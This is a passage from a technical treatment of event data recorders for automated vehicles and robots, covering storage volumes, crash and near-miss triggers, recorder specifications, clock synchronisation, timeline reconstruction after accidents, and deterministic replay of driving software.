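The eight cameras produce about 5.4 terabytes an hour before compression. That is realistic, since *The Smart Black Box* (Yao and Atkins, 2019) puts the raw output of an automated car's sensors at up to a gigabyte a second. Over 660 hours, the paper's figure for a person's average driving time in a year, the cameras would fill about 3,500 one-terabyte drives.

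Intermediate results take up very little space by comparison. Sixty-four bytes hold sixteen four-byte numbers, enough for an object's label, position, size, speed and predicted direction. A list of 100 such objects, written ten times a second, comes to 64,000 bytes a second, or about 230 megabytes an hour. The images need about 23,000 times as much. One terabyte holds 11 minutes of the images or about six months of continuous object lists.

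Compression reduces the amount of data to store. Lossless compression restores every pixel but typically shrinks camera images only by a factor of two or three, which leaves roughly two terabytes an hour. Lossy compression, such as the JPEG format, can shrink images far more by discarding detail that people hardly notice. Yao and Atkins compressed street scenes to several quality levels and ran two neural networks on them, one that finds objects and one that labels every pixel. Under strong compression the networks no longer reproduced their original results, although a person could still make out the scene. A strongly compressed video can therefore be good enough to show whether a pedestrian was there but not whether the detector would have found her. Feeding the compressed images to the driving software would let the recorder store exactly what the software received, but the detector may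 then perform slightly worse all the time.

Earlier driving studies compressed their video heavily. The Safety Pilot project collected nearly 64,400 hours of driving data and 17 terabytes of video from four greyscale cameras. It reduced the video to ten frames a second for the front and cabin views and two frames a second for the sides. If the cameras ran for all of those hours, they produced about 260 megabytes an hour, about as much as the object list. Yao and Atkins report that people could look for the causes of events in video from such studies, but that the quality was too poor for software to reconstruct the scenes.

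### Ring buffers and triggers

Most recorders handle the volume of data with a ring buffer, a fixed-size store that overwrites its oldest data when full. A car might keep the last 30 seconds of footage from all eight cameras, about 45 gigabytes, in fast memory and copy it to permanent storage only when a trigger fires.

A recorder that overwrites its oldest data first keeps a second of empty road for as long as a second of emergency braking. Yao and Atkins propose ranking data by value instead. Their software classifies each frame as normal driving, a car cutting in, hard braking, a dangerously close cut-in or a crash, and gives rarer events a higher value. It groups similar neighbouring frames, compresses the less valuable groups more heavily, and deletes the least valuable first when storage fills up. They tested it on simulated motorway traffic containing only vehicles. None of their events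 involves a pedestrian, so the recorder would treat a close pass with someone on foot as normal driving until engineers added an event for it. Yao and Atkins intend others to extend the list, but engineers would still have to foresee which events will be valuable to record.

Crash triggers have the same weakness, and pedestrians show it most clearly. In a conference presentation, Weyde (2025), in *Need for a biofidelic dummy to determine triggers for Event Data Recording*, sets out how the trigger of an ordinary EDR works:

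1. The recorder watches the car's acceleration and sets time zero when the speed changes by more than 0.8 km/h within 20 milliseconds.
2. It stores the data only if the speed then changes by 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds, or if an airbag or similar device fires.

In one of Weyde's examples, a small car drives into a stationary one at 15 km/h. Time zero comes 13 milliseconds after contact, the speed change over the next 150 milliseconds reaches 14.5 km/h, and the recorder keeps the data. A pedestrian is too light to trigger this. If a 1,600 kg car hits an 80 kg pedestrian and the two end up moving together, the car loses 80/1,680 of its speed, about a twentieth. Without braking, it would have to be travelling at nearly 170 km/h to lose the required 8 km/h.

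Measurements agree with the calculation. Weyde describes a Volkswagen that killed a pedestrian at about 100 km/h. A second recorder, fitted separately, measured a speed change of only about 6 km/h in 150 milliseconds, and the car's EDR stored nothing. In another collision the speed change was 5 km/h, but the EDR saved the data because the car had a bonnet that springs up to cushion a pedestrian's head, and it had fired. So whether investigators have a record of a death may depend on which safety features the car had.

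Weyde and Germany's Federal Highway and Transport Research Institute would rather detect pedestrian impacts by jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. Acceleration builds up gradually in hard braking but spikes when a hip strikes the bonnet. They compared staged impacts on a realistic dummy with 9,535 records from official vehicles and with ordinary driving in Berlin. Jerk above 500 metres per second cubed within 4 milliseconds, and above 1,200 within 10 milliseconds, distinguished the pedestrian impacts. The method works clearly at collision speeds above about 15 km/h. Below that, a pressure sensor behind the bumper still detects the contact, but few cars have one. The researchers want more tests before anyone fixes a threshold.

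### Near misses

A near miss produces no shock, so an acceleration threshold catches it only if somebody brakes or swerves hard. Chapman separates lagging measures, which record past harm, from leading measures, which record situations that could have led to harm. The most common leading measure is time to collision, the distance to an object divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A stationary object 22 metres ahead of a car travelling at 19 metres a second is 1.2 seconds away. A recorder could save its buffer whenever the time to collision fell below a set limit.

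A trigger based on distance or predicted path depends on the machine's own perception. In Tempe, the software did not place the woman even partly in the car's lane until 1.5 seconds before impact, so a trigger that relied on its predictions would not have fired until then. If a detector misses a pedestrian completely and the car passes half a metre from her, the trigger never fires, and these are the near misses that engineers most need to see. Signals from people, such as a passenger's emergency stop or a remote operator's intervention, are better candidates. Keeping a random sample of ordinary driving also avoids the problem, although it will capture any particular rare event only by luck.

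Loose triggers are also a problem because they fill storage quickly. At 45 gigabytes per event, a one-terabyte drive holds 22 events, and a trigger that fires ten times a day fills it in just over two days. In *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026), OICA and CLEPA, the trade associations of carmakers and parts suppliers, object that sudden deceleration is too sensitive a trigger for storing data over several months. They have an interest in cheap recorders, and their objection is much stronger for images than for the object list, since ten half-minute clips of the object list a day for six months take up about 3.5 gigabytes. But most hard braking ends without a crash, so a recorder with only a few slots could overwrite a real collision with a week of ordinary stops.

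The UN group that writes the recorder rules has not settled how to handle near misses. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a time-to-collision trigger for the DSSAD, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project*. By March 2026 the group had left near misses to a second phase of work and still had to clarify what the term means, according to meeting notes listed by GlobalAutoRegs.

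### What three specifications ask for

SAE J3197, a recommended practice from the engineers' association SAE, adds to a car's EDR the data that an automated system could supply as possibly "the only witness" to a crash. SAE International's *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021) describes its scope, and Chapman lists the data elements:

- the time, the type of trigger, and the car's latitude, longitude and heading
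- a flag for an emergency vehicle's warning
- annotated images, four a second for the five seconds before the trigger
- the system's control of the car's motion, and the braking, gear, steering and speed changes that it requested
- a passenger's emergency stop, if the car has one
- a flag showing that the record is complete

The annotated images are the best idea in the list. Each must show the traffic-light status and the path and acceleration of every object the system identified. A pedestrian who appears in the picture without an annotation is direct evidence that perception failed, which investigators could not establish from the picture or the object list alone. The images also need little storage, since twenty colour images of a million pixels each take about 60 megabytes uncompressed.

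SAE International justifies the five-second window by saying that no facts show a longer recording would change the outcome of any crash analysis. This is hard to accept, because in Tempe the first detection and the first change of label would both have fallen outside the window, and NHTSA's research on ordinary crashes also found five seconds too short. For impact and rollover sensors, the recommendation extends to 250 milliseconds after the crash, less than the 0.7 seconds the Tempe operator took to brake after impact.

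Chapman also points out that, apart from the emergency stop, the list has no entries for switching the automation on or off or for handing over control. This leaves out the most basic use of event flags. Chapman argues too that the triggers would capture only very severe incidents. That looks too strong for pedestrian collisions, because J3197 starts recording at a speed change of 0.5 mph (0.8 km/h) within 20 milliseconds, and Weyde's tests with dummies often reached that figure. The recommendation also names pedestrian-impact detection as a separate trigger, though most near misses would still go unrecorded.

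Chen and Hynd listed the data available in an automated vehicle that might be useful to investigators, and asked TRL's collision investigators to sort it into "must haves" and "nice to haves". For each priority item they drafted a specification that weighed its value against the burden on manufacturers, then checked it against existing standards to confirm that vehicles could supply the data. They also wrote imagined incidents to show why each item was necessary. The summary of their work describes this method but omits the sorted list. It gives three purposes the list must serve: establishing who or what was responsible, understanding the circumstances, and revealing safety problems. Imagined incidents come close to the sufficiency test, because they justify an item by showing that investigators could not reconstruct a plausible incident without it. However, this method can miss necessary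 items if nobody thinks of an incident that requires them.

The 2022 draft standard for an ethical black box, by Winfield and colleagues, is simpler and open to anyone. It defines three types of plain-text record. One meta data record identifies the robot, its maker, the person responsible and the recorder. One "data data" record gives the number of stored records and the dates of the oldest and newest. The rest are robot data records, which the recorder writes in order until its memory is full and then overwrites from the first. Every record includes its size, the date and time, and a checksum, a number computed from the contents and used to detect accidental corruption.

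Robot data records may contain these fields:

| Type of data | Fields in the draft |
|---|---|
| Movement | Position demanded of each motor, and position reached |
| Sensing | Touch, infrared, line-following, gyroscope, acceleration and temperature readings; sound clips; camera stills |
| Decisions | A four-digit code for the chosen action, with an optional reason in words |
| Conversation | Text commands to the robot, and its replies |
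| Condition | Battery level; wireless connection and signal strength |
| Anything else | Fields that the manufacturer defines |

The draft has fields for both demanded and reached positions, as the NTSB urged for aircraft, and it lets manufacturers add their own fields, as *Towards a Unified Model of Accountability Infrastructures* recommends. But every field in this table is optional, and so is the robot's version number. A recorder that wrote only times, sizes and checksums would comply with the draft, and a run that ended in a collision could leave the same log as one that did not. Some flexibility makes sense, because a robot without a camera cannot store images. J3197 requires an emergency-stop entry if the car has the equipment, and the draft could do the same for its own fields.

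The suggested recording intervals are also long. By default, the recorder stores motor positions and short-range sensor readings every two seconds and a camera still every ten. A delivery robot moving at a walking pace of 1.4 metres a second covers nearly three metres between readings and 14 metres between pictures, so it could hit a pedestrian and drive on without recording her in either. Winfield and colleagues offer these intervals as starting points, and a maker can shorten them.

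Each robot data record must include the time on the robot's own clock, next to the time on the recorder's clock, because the two may disagree.

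## Putting all the data on one timeline

With both clock readings in a record, an investigator can see how far the robot's and recorder's clocks disagreed at that moment. Most machines have many more than two clocks. Agrawal, Bhanderi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hardware-triggered Time Synchronization of Roadside Multi-lidar, Multi-camera Measurement System* that each sensor generally has its own clock and rate, typically 30 images a second for a camera and 10 or 20 sweeps a second for a lidar. The Uber test car carried 20 such sensors, besides its computers. Remote operators' desks and company servers add clocks outside the vehicle. Someone has to convert all these readings to a single scale before anyone can establish whether a brake command came before or after the software detected a pedestrian.

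### Offset, drift, latency and jitter

| Term | Meaning | Example | What an investigator can do about it later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock offset | The difference between two clocks at one moment | The lidar's clock is 50 ms ahead of the main computer's | Subtract it, if it is known |
| Clock drift | The rate at which the offset grows | One clock gains 20 microseconds on the other every second | Measure the offset at two moments and draw a line between them |
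| Latency | The time between an event and its arrival at the next stage | An image reaches the detector 70 ms after the exposure | Subtract it, if it is known and constant |
| Jitter | The variation in latency | The next image takes 95 ms and the one after it 60 ms | Estimate its size and widen the error margin |

A quartz crystal drives most computer clocks, and a cheap one is commonly off by 20 parts per million. At that rate, two clocks that agreed when the machine set off can differ by 72 milliseconds an hour later (3,600 s × 0.00002 = 0.072 s). The Uber car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph, or 17.4 metres a second, and at that speed a car travels 1.25 metres in 72 milliseconds. An error of this size can make a brake command and an impact appear in the wrong order.

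Occasional synchronisation limits clock errors but does not remove them. According to *Spatiotemporal Feature Alignment and Weighted Fusion in Collaborative Perception* (2026), a paper on cars that share sensor data, any offset left after synchronisation shifts the timestamps by a nearly fixed amount, while leftover drift makes them less certain as time passes since the last synchronisation. A recorder should therefore log each synchronisation as an event, with the correction the software applied.

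### Measuring an offset over a network

A device can't simply ask another computer for the time, because the answer is already out of date when it arrives, by an unknown amount. The Precision Time Protocol, which the engineering standard IEEE 1588 defines, gets round this by sending messages in both directions. One clock serves as the reference, and every other device measures its own offset from it:

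1. The reference sends a message and notes the time on its own clock, t1.
2. The device receives the message and notes the time on its own clock, t2.
3. The device sends a message back and notes the time on its own clock, t3.
4. The reference receives that message, notes the time on its own clock, t4, and sends the value of t4 to the device.

Let θ be the amount by which the device's clock is ahead, and let d be the travel time, which the protocol assumes to be the same in both directions. The first message appears to take longer than it did, because the clock at the receiving end is ahead, and the second appears to take less time:

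t2 − t1 = d + θ

t4 − t3 = d − θ

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves 2θ, and adding them leaves 2d. Hence

offset θ = ((t2 − t1) − (t4 − t3)) / 2

delay d = ((t2 − t1) + (t4 − t3)) / 2

For example, a device's clock might be 50 ms ahead of the reference clock, on a network where messages take 10 ms. The reference sends a message at 1,000 ms, and it arrives at 1,010 ms, when the device's clock reads 1,060. The device replies when its clock reads 1,100, which is 1,050 by the reference clock, and the reply arrives at 1,060. Subtracting each message's recorded send time from its recorded arrival time gives 60 ms and −40 ms. The offset is therefore (60 + 40)/2 = 50 ms and the delay is (60 − 40)/2 = 10 ms, both correct.

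If the outward message instead takes 14 ms and the reply 6 ms, the differences become 64 and −44, and the formula gives an offset of 54 ms. The error of 4 ms is half the difference between the two delays, and the same algebra shows that this always holds. The error can't be detected from the four timestamps, because a clock that really was 54 ms ahead, on a network with equal delays, would have produced the same numbers. *PTPsec* (2024), a paper on protecting the protocol, calls equal delays an "indispensable assumption". *Robust Clock Skew and Offset Estimation for IEEE 1588* (2020) notes that a device can correct for unequal delays only if someone already knows how the two are related.

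The error is half the difference between the two messages' travel times. Since neither time can be negative, the error can't exceed the delay that the formula gives, which was 10 ms in both cases here. For a remote operator whose messages take 100 ms to travel to the car and back over a mobile network, the limit is 50 ms, or the 0.87 metres of travel worked out above. If the recorder stores the measured delay next to each offset, investigators have an error margin that holds even when the two messages take different times.

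### Clocks inside the vehicle

Much of the difference in travel time between paths comes from queues. If software reads the clock before handing over the message, the message may then wait behind others before it leaves the computer, and that wait is counted as travel time. Hardware timestamping avoids this by using a circuit at the network port to record when the message passes, after any queue. *P4-TAS* (2025), a design for a network switch, uses a chip that takes these timestamps with nanosecond resolution. According to *PTPsec*, the protocol can keep clocks within a microsecond of each other. A car at 39 mph travels less than a fiftieth of a millimetre in that time.

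In-vehicle networks commonly use IEEE 802.1AS, a restricted version of the protocol for networks in which messages pass through several switches. Neighbouring devices first measure the delay of the cable between them with a two-way exchange. The reference then sends an empty message called Sync, followed by a second one, Follow_Up, which carries the exact time Sync left. According to *Clock Synchronization in Virtualized Distributed Real-Time Systems using IEEE 802.1AS and ACRN* (2021), Follow_Up also carries a running total of the cable delays along the way and the time each switch held the message.

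Suppose the Sync message leaves at exactly noon and spends 1 microsecond in the first cable, 40 in a switch and 1 in the second cable. When it reaches the lidar, the true time is 42 microseconds past noon. If the lidar's clock reads 100 microseconds past noon, it is 58 microseconds ahead, and the lidar corrects it. Because the switch reports how long it held the message, a queue inside it no longer distorts the result. *Evaluating the Performance of Over-the-Air Time Synchronization for 5G and TSN Integration* (2021) notes that the method still assumes equal delays in both directions on each link. This is much more likely to be true of a few metres of cable between two neighbouring devices than of a whole network.

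Satellite navigation gives a common time to machines that share no network. A receiver puts out an electrical pulse at the start of each second and a message identifying which second it was. On the test car that recorded the *Canadian Adverse Driving Conditions Dataset* (2020), the lidar set its clock from these two signals, and an electrical signal triggered each camera image. Reception fails in tunnels, where each clock drifts by itself, but a drift of 20 parts per million adds only 3.6 ms in three minutes. Larger errors come from mislabelling. If software attaches the wrong message to a pulse, every timestamp is wrong by exactly one second. GPS time also ignores leap seconds and has been 18 seconds ahead of civil time since 2017, so a log that mixes the two will contain a false 18-second gap.

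So a well-designed vehicle can keep its internal clocks together far more closely than an accident investigation needs. Its timestamps can differ much more from outside time, because the rules for DSSAD allow an error of one second either way. The car at 39 mph travels 17 metres in one second.

### Three times for one image

Perfect clocks do not help if the software reads them at the wrong moment. A single camera image has at least three times:

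- the capture time, when light hit the sensor
- the send time, when the camera's software passed the image on as a message
- the read time, when the detector took the message from its queue

Suppose light reaches the camera at 14:02:07.350, the camera's software sends the image at .385, the detector reads it at .420 and the brake command follows at .450. An investigator needs the time the light arrived to work out where the pedestrian was standing, but needs the time the detector read the image to judge the detector and planner alone, because the detector had no image before then. The whole machine took 100 ms to react. If the log kept only read times, the reaction would appear to take 30 ms, and a car travelling at 39 mph would appear 1.2 metres further along the road than it was when the camera took the picture.

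Common log formats do not guarantee a record of when data was captured. MCAP, a file format that robot developers use for recorded messages, has one field for the time of logging and another for the time of publication, as Kaitai Struct's *MCAP* shows. Neither is the capture time, which the message contains only if the camera's software put it there. MCAP's specification provides for looking up messages by log time, but sorting them this way gives an investigator the order in which the recorder received the data, which may differ from the order in which things happened.

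A spinning lidar captures points continuously, so a sweep has no single capture time. At ten turns a second, one sweep takes 100 ms, during which a car at 39 mph travels 1.7 metres. The Canadian team used the car's own motion to adjust every point to the moment when the beam pointed straight ahead, shifting points on the left of the sweep forward in time and those on the right backward. This puts walls and parked cars in the right place, but not a cyclist, who may have moved half a metre during the sweep.

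*CATS-V2V* (2025), a dataset recorded by cars that share sensor data, shows how much the choice of time affects the match between lidar and camera data. The match is measured by overlap, which is the area that two outlines of an object share divided by the area they cover together. Pairing sweeps and images by their file timestamps gave an average overlap of 0.37. Using the time when the beam crossed each camera's view raised it to 0.45, and using the average time of the lidar points on each object raised it to 0.46. The first correction, which produced most of the gain, needs only a record of how the lidar turns.

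### Clocks that jump backwards

A computer's wall clock shows the date and time of day. A time service that corrects the clock may set it back. Suppose a robot's planner commands a stop at 14:02:07.350, the service then sets the clock back by 200 ms, and the wheels stop 150 ms after the command. The log records the stop at 14:02:07.300, 50 ms before the command.

Computers also have a monotonic clock, a counter that starts when the machine does and never runs backwards. It would show the 150 ms correctly, but it starts again after every restart, and its readings can't be compared directly between machines. MCAP accepts times from either kind of clock, since it counts them from a "user-understood epoch", such as the start of 1970 or the moment the robot booted. An outside investigator may not know which epoch a recording uses.

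An easy remedy is to log both clock readings at least once a second. The difference between them should stay almost constant, so a sudden change of 200 ms shows when a clock was reset and by how much.

### Which event came first

The outcome of an investigation often depends on the order of events, and exact times are only a means of establishing that order. Suppose a detector on one computer reports a pedestrian at 0.400 s, and a planner on a second computer issues "forward" at 0.405 s. If the two clocks may differ by 10 ms, the timestamps can't show whether the planner failed to act on the report or had not yet received it.

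The computer scientist Lamport (1978), in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, showed how to define order without any physical clock. One event happened before another in three cases:

1. Both occur in the same process (a running program), and the first comes earlier.
2. The first is the sending of a message and the second is the receipt of that message.
3. A chain of such steps leads from the first to the second.

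Two events are concurrent if no chain connects them in either direction. Lamport interprets "a happened before b" to mean that a could have influenced b, so concurrent events could not have influenced each other.

In the pedestrian case, if the planner's log shows that it read the detector's message 812 and then issued "forward", the report happened before the command, whatever the clocks read, and the fault lies in the planning. If the planner read message 812 only after issuing the command, the two were concurrent, so the planner could not have used the report, and investigators should look at why it arrived late. The message numbers that reveal dropped messages can also supply this evidence, provided the recorder stores where each message was read in the program's sequence of steps.

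Lamport also gave a way to number events so that an event that happened before another always has the smaller number. Each process keeps a counter and raises it between events. Every message carries the sender's current number, and a process that receives a message raises its own counter above that number if necessary. If a detector at 41 sends a report to a planner at 17, the planner's counter jumps to 42 on receipt, and the command that follows is number 43. A smaller number does not prove that an event happened first, because an unconnected event in the brake controller might be number 12 without having happened before anything in the detector. An investigator can conclude only that the event with the larger number did not happen before the other in Lamport's sense. In a later scheme called vector clocks, each process keeps a counter for every process, so investigators can tell concurrent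 events from ordered ones.

A program may also produce a different output if it receives the same messages in a different order, which makes faithful replay harder.

The scheme counts only messages inside the system, which is a serious gap for machines on a street. If a pedestrian sees a robot lurch and steps back into the road, the lurch influenced the step through sight, not through a message. Lamport recognised that message order can conflict with what people outside the system observe, and reintroduced physical clocks to prevent this. Investigators also need physical clocks to calculate speeds, distances and reaction times.

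### What timing errors do to perception

Wrong timestamps can cause an accident as well as obscure one. Automated vehicles use sensor fusion to combine camera images, which are good for recognising objects, with lidar points, which are good for measuring distance. *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues, 2025) explains that the software usually pairs an image with the lidar sweep whose timestamp is nearest, if the gap is within a set tolerance. The software has no access to the true capture times. In the paper's example, a lidar sweep that should have the timestamp 163 ms has 183 ms instead, so the software pairs it with the wrong image, and the log would show two closely matching timestamps.

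*AsyncBEV* (Wang, Caesar and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a detector's performance drops when it receives current images with lidar data up to half a second old. The tests used nuScenes, a public collection of driving data from Boston and Singapore. The scores below are mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more objects in the right place with fewer false alarms.

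| Correction | All objects, no delay | All objects, 0.5 s delay | Moving objects, no delay | Moving objects, 0.5 s delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.3 | 24.8 | 36.8 | 9.0 |
| For the car's own motion | 70.3 | 54.1 | 36.8 | 11.9 |
| AsyncBEV: also estimates how other objects moved | 69.8 | 66.4 | 36.8 | 32.3 |

Correcting for the car's own motion restores most of the score, but nearly all of the gain is on stationary objects. Moving people and vehicles, which matter most in a crash, remain almost as hard to detect as with no correction. Wang and colleagues accept that half a second is an extreme delay, but they also found a substantial drop at 50 ms. Their own method recovers much of the loss, but only if the software is given the correct delay. A wrong timestamp would make it shift objects by the wrong amount.

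Shahriar and colleagues found that a delay of one lidar sweep cut a detector's score for cars by up to 88.5 percent. That is their worst case, and they used different detectors and data from Wang, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable. They also found that object-tracking software depended more on the camera, losing 73 percent of its tracking accuracy for cars when images were three frames late.

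Agrawal and colleagues mounted lidars and cameras on a mast outside a school and set the lidar to trigger each camera after an adjustable delay, to allow for the time the beam took to reach that camera's view. They then measured the share of lidar points on a road user that fell inside the person's or vehicle's outline in the image. For a pedestrian 30 to 50 metres from the left camera, the share fell from 58 percent at a delay of 25 ms to 25 percent at 35 ms. But a person walking at 1.4 metres a second moves only 1.4 centimetres in 10 ms, which could hardly halve the overlap. The car in the test moved about 8 centimetres in that time, and its share barely changed. Differences between scenes may explain much of the drop, because the team recorded each delay setting in separate scenes and few lidar points land on a distant pedestrian.

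*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) classes timing offsets between sensors as software faults, because they come from latency or from how a sensor's built-in software applies timestamps. If a recorder replaces faulty timestamps with corrected ones, a run in which the software fused the wrong pair of readings leaves the same log as a run in which it fused the right pair. The log then fails the sufficiency test on the fault that caused the crash. Recorders should keep the original timestamps and store corrected times in a separate field.

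### Rebuilding a timeline after an accident

According to *Methodology for Reconciliation of Different Forms of Electronic Data*, an article on crash reconstruction, crash recorders, videos and traffic-signal records often lack a common timestamp or recording rate, but investigators can align records that capture the same identifiable moment.

Suppose a delivery robot's log and a shop's security video both show the robot setting off from a kerb, at 14:00:10.0 by the robot's clock and 14:03:12.4 by the video's. The video's clock is 182.4 seconds ahead. Forty minutes later both show the robot stopping at a door, at 14:40:10.0 and 14:43:12.6. The offset has grown by 0.2 seconds in 2,400, a drift of about 83 parts per million. If the robot logged a collision at 14:10:10.0, a quarter of the way between the two events, the offset at that moment was 182.45 seconds and the collision should appear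 at 14:13:12.45 on the video. One shared event gives the offset, a second gives the drift, and a third tests whether the drift was steady. Events on both sides of the collision are more useful than two events before it, because the investigator can estimate the offset between known points instead of projecting it beyond them.

The two traces must also come from the same event. Matching a brake command in the log with the brake lights in the video misaligns the two recordings by the delay between the command and the lights, and every later comparison will contain that error.

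Aviation has practised this for decades, because cockpit voice recorders and flight data recorders have traditionally run on independent clocks and stored no timestamps. Whenever a pilot presses the switch to speak on the radio, the flight data recorder stores a 1 in place of a 0, and the voice recorder captures the speech. Writing in the NTSB's *Journal of Accident Investigation* (2006), the board's engineer Joseph Gregor describes a way to match the two patterns automatically, called cross-correlation. A computer slides one pattern along the other and, at each position, counts the seconds in which both show the switch pressed:

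Z(n) = Σ FDR(k) × CVR(k + n)

Here FDR and CVR are the two patterns, k counts the seconds and n is the shift. If the flight data are 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0 and the voice recording is 1, 1, 0, 1, the counts for successive shifts are 1, 1, 3 and 1, so the third position is the match. Over a real flight, the peak can be unmistakable even though sampling once per second misses some very short calls.

The shift gives the offset. Gregor then fits a straight line to the matched events, t(CVR) = b × t(FDR) + C, where b is the ratio of the two clock rates and C is the remaining offset. For two healthy recorders, b was 1.0001. A radio call that air traffic control also recorded links both recordings to the time of day.

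The method proved useful on a Dornier 328 whose crew reported smoke in the cockpit on 2 May 2002. Engineers had been aligning its recordings by hand, assuming a power interruption each time the match slipped. They needed so many separate segments that they began to doubt the procedure, rightly, since enough segments will make almost any two logs fit. Cross-correlation gave a single straight line with b = 0.9831. The manufacturer then found that the aircraft sent its recorder 61 groups of data a minute, though everyone had assumed one group a second. The resulting ratio is 60/61, or 0.9836. Over half an hour, that mistake would have stretched the flight data by 30 seconds.

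Some flight recorders still don't timestamp their data. On 29 January 2025 an Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional jet collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. According to AVweb's *NTSB Delayed In Altitude Verification Of Collision Aircraft*, investigators had to combine data from both aircraft's recorders with radio recordings and radar, and create timestamps by hand for the helicopter's flight data, which had none. Marine Link reported that validating the timestamps took additional time.

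Flightradar24's *PSA Airlines CRJ 700 collides with US military helicopter in Washington DC* (2025) reproduces the resulting timeline. The controller asked at 20:47:39 whether the helicopter crew could see the jet. A traffic warning sounded in the jet's cockpit at 20:47:40, the controller told the helicopter to pass behind the jet at 20:47:42, and the two aircraft collided at 20:47:59. The NTSB's final report adds that a conflict alert had appeared on the controller's display at 20:47:33. The controller's question and the cockpit warning are only a second apart and come from different recordings, so an alignment error of little more than a second would reverse their order.

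Even that precision was too coarse for one of the investigators' questions. *NTSB examines altitude, radio discrepancies in Black Hawk mid-air crash* (Huber, 2025) reported that they were considering whether radio calls had been "stepped on", meaning that one transmission blocked part of another. A blocked phrase can last well under a second, so investigators must align the recordings more finely than that to find it.

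## Deterministic replay

Once investigators have all the data on one timeline, they can see, for example, that a planner read message 812 and then commanded "forward". To find out how the planner got from the message to the command, an engineer can run it again on the recorded messages and pause it at any step to inspect its memory. This replay is good evidence about an accident only if it repeats the original run. A deterministic program gives the same output for the same starting state, inputs and order of events, but robot software often needs extra work to be deterministic.

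### Why the inputs fix the whole run

A running program is a series of steps. Let s(0) be the starting state, meaning everything in the program's memory, and let x(0), x(1), x(2) and so on be the inputs in the order in which the program takes them. A fixed function F turns the current state and the next input into the next state:

s(k + 1) = F(s(k), x(k))

Suppose a replay begins with the recorded starting state and takes the recorded inputs in the recorded order. The replay and the original run agree at step 0. If they agree at step k, they apply the same function to the same state and input, so they also agree at step k + 1. By induction they agree at every step, and so do their outputs, which depend only on the state and the inputs. A recorder that keeps the starting state and the ordered inputs could therefore leave out the object lists, predicted paths and plans, because engineers can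 recompute them. It is still worth keeping some of them to check the replay.

The proof needs four assumptions, and each rules something out:

- F stays the same. This rules out replaying on updated software, other network weights or a chip that rounds differently, and also any step whose result varies by itself.
- The starting state is complete. Engineers can't start the software from scratch if the robot had already been tracking the pedestrian for five seconds.
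- The inputs are complete. Clock readings, random numbers and answers from the operating system count as inputs, although no sensor produced them.
- The order is the same. Suppose a planner stores each object list it receives and computes a command whenever its timer fires. If a list containing a pedestrian arrives just before the timer fires, the command is "stop". If it arrives just after, the command is "forward".

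If the replay diverges from the log, at least one of these assumptions has failed. A matching replay does not prove that the log was complete, because a missing input may have made no difference in that run.

### Three standards of success

A replay can match the recorded run more or less closely:

- Identical bits: every number in the replay equals the original down to the last binary digit. A recorder can make this cheap to check by storing a hash of the state at each step. Ten 32-byte hashes a second take about 1.2 megabytes an hour, and the first hash that differs shows where the replay diverged.
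- Identical decisions: the software picks the same labels, paths and commands at the same steps, although the scores behind them may differ in the last digits.
- Similar behaviour: the robot does roughly the same thing, such as stopping within 10 centimetres of where it stopped before.

A replay that reproduces the robot's decisions is usually enough to tell whether perception or planning failed. It can mislead if the robot stops for a pedestrian in one run and for a shadow in the other, so engineers should also compare the object lists. Requiring only similar behaviour is a weak standard for accidents, because someone has to choose how much difference to allow. A fifth of a second matters little in ordinary traffic, but in the Tempe crash it was the entire time between the alert and the impact.

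### Why two runs differ

| Source of variation | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Thread scheduling | Two threads (parts of a program that run at the same time) write to the same variable, and the operating system's timing settles which one writes last | Run one thread at a time and log each switch |
| Message arrival order | The planner reads the pedestrian report before its timer fires in one run and after it in the next | Log the order of reading, or fix it in advance |
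| Clock reads | The software drops any object it last saw over 500 ms ago; a replay that reads the office clock finds every object too old | Return the recorded time |
| Random numbers | The planner draws different candidate paths | Log the seed or the numbers themselves |
| Uninitialised memory | A program reads a memory location before writing to it and gets whatever earlier code left there | Restore the memory exactly, or clear it before use |
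| Parallel arithmetic | Processor cores add the same numbers in a different order and round differently | Fix the order of addition, or log the result |

Message order can vary a great deal even when nothing goes wrong. Many robots run on ROS 2, an open-source framework that divides the software into nodes, which exchange messages through named channels. *Deterministic Execution of ROS 2 Applications via Lingua Franca* (Teper, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports twenty one-minute runs of a 24-node imitation of the open-source driving software Autoware, all with the same workload. Its planner receives six kinds of message, which makes 15 pairs. For 12 of the pairs, how often one message came before the other shifted by more than ten percentage points between runs, and for three pairs the usual order reversed completely. The paper cites earlier research warning that a car told to stop and then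 reverse might process "reverse" before it had stopped.

Parallel arithmetic causes differences because computers round after every addition. A 32-bit number holds about seven significant decimal digits, and around 10^8 the numbers it can represent are 8 apart. The sum −10^8 + 1 therefore rounds back to −10^8, and the position of the brackets changes the answer:

(10^8 − 10^8) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1

10^8 + (−10^8 + 1) = 10^8 − 10^8 = 0

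If a network computed a braking score by adding these three terms, and the robot braked whenever the score exceeded 0.5, it would brake with one order of addition and drive on with the other. Real differences are normally far smaller. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) gives the example of 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2, whose sum differs in the last bits depending on the order. A difference that small matters only if the score is almost exactly at the threshold, say 0.50000006 in one run and 0.49999997 in the other.

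Even then, the harm is often slight, because the next image probably pushes the score clearly to one side. A car that processes 30 images a second would brake a thirtieth of a second late and travel about 0.6 metres further at 39 mph. The harm is greater if the decision changes the data the software keeps. Uber's software dropped a pedestrian's history at each change of label. In software like that, a rounding error that changes a label from "vehicle" to "other" also alters later predictions.

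### How to make a program repeat itself

Engineers make a program repeatable in five steps. The free debugging tool rr, which Mozilla developers built for work on the Firefox browser, illustrates each one. *Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability* (O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) describes rr's design.

1. Choose a recording boundary. The software inside the boundary runs again during replay, while everything outside supplies only stored results. rr draws the boundary between the program and the operating system.
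2. Capture everything that crosses the boundary. Whenever the program asks the operating system for something, such as the contents of a file or a network message, rr stores the answer. During replay the operating system does not repeat the work, and rr copies the stored answer into the program's memory.
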